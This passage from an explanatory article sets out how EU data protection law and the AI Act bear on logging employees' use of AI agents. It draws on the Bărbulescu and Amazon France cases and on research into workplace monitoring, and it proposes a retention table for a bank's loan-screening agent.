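- **Impact assessment:** before any processing likely to put people at high risk, it must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and how to reduce the risks.

Employers can rarely rely on consent to process workers' data, because few employees feel free to refuse. A legal obligation can justify keeping the logs that the AI Act requires, but only once that obligation applies. For other logs, a private employer will usually rely on its legitimate interests. It must then identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the workers' rights don't outweigh it. EU regulators advise that processing usually needs an impact assessment if it meets two of their risk criteria, which include systematic monitoring and the use of data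 about vulnerable people, such as employees.

The GDPR also restricts using personal data for new purposes. If a bank keeps a log to investigate security breaches, a manager can't simply use it later to rank staff by speed.

A law that requires data retention can itself violate privacy. *Flash 1 2026* (2026), ACA-Europe's digest of European court rulings, describes a case in which the Czech Supreme Court confirmed that the state must apologise to a person whose privacy it had violated. Czech law had required the retention of traffic and location data on nearly all users of electronic communications. Although these records were metadata, the court found that they allowed concrete conclusions about people's private lives. The AI Act's duty is much narrower, since it concerns the operation of particular systems.

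Workers may struggle to get compensation if a log leaks. The same digest reports that Denmark's Supreme Court rejected claims over a stolen laptop holding data on about 20,000 residents of a municipality, because there was no evidence that anyone had opened the data or that the claimants had suffered harm. The court said that fear can count as damage only if it has an objective basis. Deleting unnecessary data before a leak therefore protects workers better than a right to sue after one.

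### When an employer may read messages

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. The 45-page transcript included messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of its equipment, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

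In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his private life. It told national courts to consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring beforehand
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger for reading content
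- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the employer used the results for and how they affected the employee
- whether there were safeguards, above all against reading content without prior notice.

The court held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", so the ban on personal use did not decide the case on its own. The same reasoning should protect an employee who asks the company's AI assistant about a medical problem, even if company rules forbid it.

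The tests favour a system that searches metadata first and opens the text only after an alert. They don't rule out reading text, and an investigator will sometimes need to, as in the shop's case. But a company that gives every manager a searchable archive of prompts would find nearly every test hard to meet.

### Amazon's 31 days of warehouse data

Amazon's French warehouse workers carry scanners that record each item they handle. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* says Amazon used the scanners to track 43 quality indicators. One indicator let supervisors see the time of each scan, the worker's latest error and any interruptions.

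France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator considered three indicators unlawful. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded scanner interruptions of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify even very short pauses.

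It also found that Amazon shouldn't have kept all the data and indicators for 31 days. Supervisors could use real-time data to help someone who was struggling or to move staff between tasks. For planning, training and appraisals, weekly totals for each worker would be enough.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed the finding on the three indicators. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court found that the speed indicator was used to detect storage errors and didn't dictate how fast people worked. The idle-time indicator applied only after more than ten minutes without a scan. The court interpreted the third indicator more narrowly than the regulator had, saying it covered activity just before and after scheduled breaks.

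The court reduced the fine to €15 million but upheld the finding on retention, because Amazon had to show why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days and hadn't done so. Being allowed to collect detailed data for immediate use didn't entitle the company to keep all of it for a month.

This doesn't make 31 days a general limit. A bank could defend a longer period for a security log if it showed that some breaches, like Anthropic's April incidents, take months to discover. It would still have to justify keeping each field that long, because the time of a database query may be useful for months after the employee's typing speed has become irrelevant.

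Several people at Amazon also shared one account for viewing surveillance video, and its password was too weak, which made it harder to trace who had watched the recordings. An employer that monitors its staff needs an equally reliable record of who does the monitoring.

### What monitoring does to workers

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. A correlation of 0 means there is no relationship, and 1 or −1 means there is a perfect one.

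| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. But employers often justify monitoring by saying that it improves performance, and the average result does not support this claim.

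Ravid and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring of every form was associated with more stress, though workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

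The evidence on trust is more limited. Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015) found, in a survey of 500 Australian employees, that those under more electronic monitoring trusted management less. The relationship appeared only among manual workers, so it may not hold for bank staff. The survey also can't show whether monitoring reduced trust or employers monitored more where trust was already low.

Monitoring aimed at misconduct may work better than these averages suggest. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Detected theft fell by roughly a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing employees changed their behaviour. The software looked for suspicious transactions, so it was more like an audit log than a measure of idle time. Employees may well find a log less stressful than a daily productivity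 score if they know it is used only to investigate specific breaches, but these studies don't test that for AI logs.

### A log for a bank's loan agent

Suppose a bank's loan officers use an AI agent to screen applicants for personal loans. The agent checks documents, looks up credit records and recommends a decision, which an officer accepts or overrides. The agent is a high-risk system because it assesses creditworthiness.

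The table gives one reasonable design. The bank could hardly meet Article 12's purposes or its GDPR security duties without the fields marked "must", although the Act itself doesn't list them. The periods are minimums or choices for this example, and national credit law may require longer ones.

| Field | Record it? | Who may look, and when | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application number, time, agent and model version | Must | Credit-risk team, for routine checks | With the credit file |
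| Applicant's data used by the agent | Must, as a link to the credit file | Credit-risk team, for a sample check or complaint | With the credit file |
| Agent's recommendation and reasons | Must | Credit-risk team, for a sample check or complaint | With the credit file |
| Officer's decision and reason for any override | Must | Credit-risk team, for a sample check or complaint | With the credit file |
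| Officer's identity | Must, as a staff code | Compliance officer, who can look up the name once a case is open | With the entry it belongs to |
| Tool calls, refusals and errors | Must | Security team, when a rule fires | After six months |
| Officer's instructions about an application | Must | Complaints investigator, after a complaint or alert | After six months |
| Officer's other messages to the agent | May | Compliance officer with a second person's approval, after an alert | After 30 days |
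| Whether the officer opened the evidence | May | Credit-risk team, as weekly totals | Single entries after seven days, totals after six months |
| Keystrokes, screenshots and idle time | No | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Who opened the log | Must | Data protection officer, monthly and after a complaint | After one year |

If an alert or complaint leads to an investigation, the bank copies the relevant entries into a case file and keeps them until the case ends. The bank also needs to protect the log from being altered, for example with a hash chain.

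Only some of the officer's messages can affect an applicant. If an officer tells the agent to treat a self-employed applicant as a bad risk, that instruction is an input to the recommendation, and the bank needs a record of it to explain a refusal. A question about how to word an email is not an input to the recommendation. The bank can separate the two kinds of message by giving the agent one window for applications and another for general help.

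The field recording whether officers opened the evidence is a compromise. It can reveal that officers are approving recommendations without reading anything, the kind of failure the *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper describes. Weekly totals are enough to detect this. A second-by-second record would show little more about the quality of the checks, and it would resemble the data that cost Amazon €15 million. The French court allowed Amazon to measure idle time to run its warehouse, but the bank has no comparable reason to measure it in a log for auditing loan decisions.

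Suppose that on 3 January 2028 an officer uses the agent to look up a neighbour's debts. A rule flags any credit lookup without an open application. The security team sees the staff code, the time and the customer number, and asks whether the lookup had a legitimate purpose. If nobody can give one, the compliance officer gets approval to identify the officer and read the messages.

Suppose the bank had no such rule and the neighbour complained in May. The bank would have deleted the messages on 2 February but would keep the tool call until 3 July. That metadata would be enough to prove that the officer had looked up the record without an application, though not what the officer had wanted to know. The neighbour could also ask for information about the lookup. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers are entitled to the dates and purposes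 of lookups, but not normally to the names of the staff who made them.

Other problems take months to detect, and detecting them requires no information about staff. Suppose the agent recommends approval for 60% of applicants over 30 but 54% of equally creditworthy younger ones. The bank needs about 1,060 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it gets 180 a month from each, that takes about six months. The bank would probably miss the pattern with a 30-day log, so it has a good reason to keep the applicants' data and the recommendations longer than the officers' messages.

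Before it starts logging, the bank should carry out an impact assessment and tell its officers which fields it records, who can open them and why. It should also say that managers won't use the log to measure productivity. If a manager later wants to do that, the bank has to assess the new purpose separately.

Whether the Act applies also depends on the type of detector. A simple rule such as the one for unexplained lookups probably isn't an AI system under the Act. But if the bank used a language model to read officers' messages and assess their conduct, that model could itself count as a high-risk system, because the Act's list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. From December 2027 the bank would then have to tell its officers about the model before using it and keep logs of its assessments.
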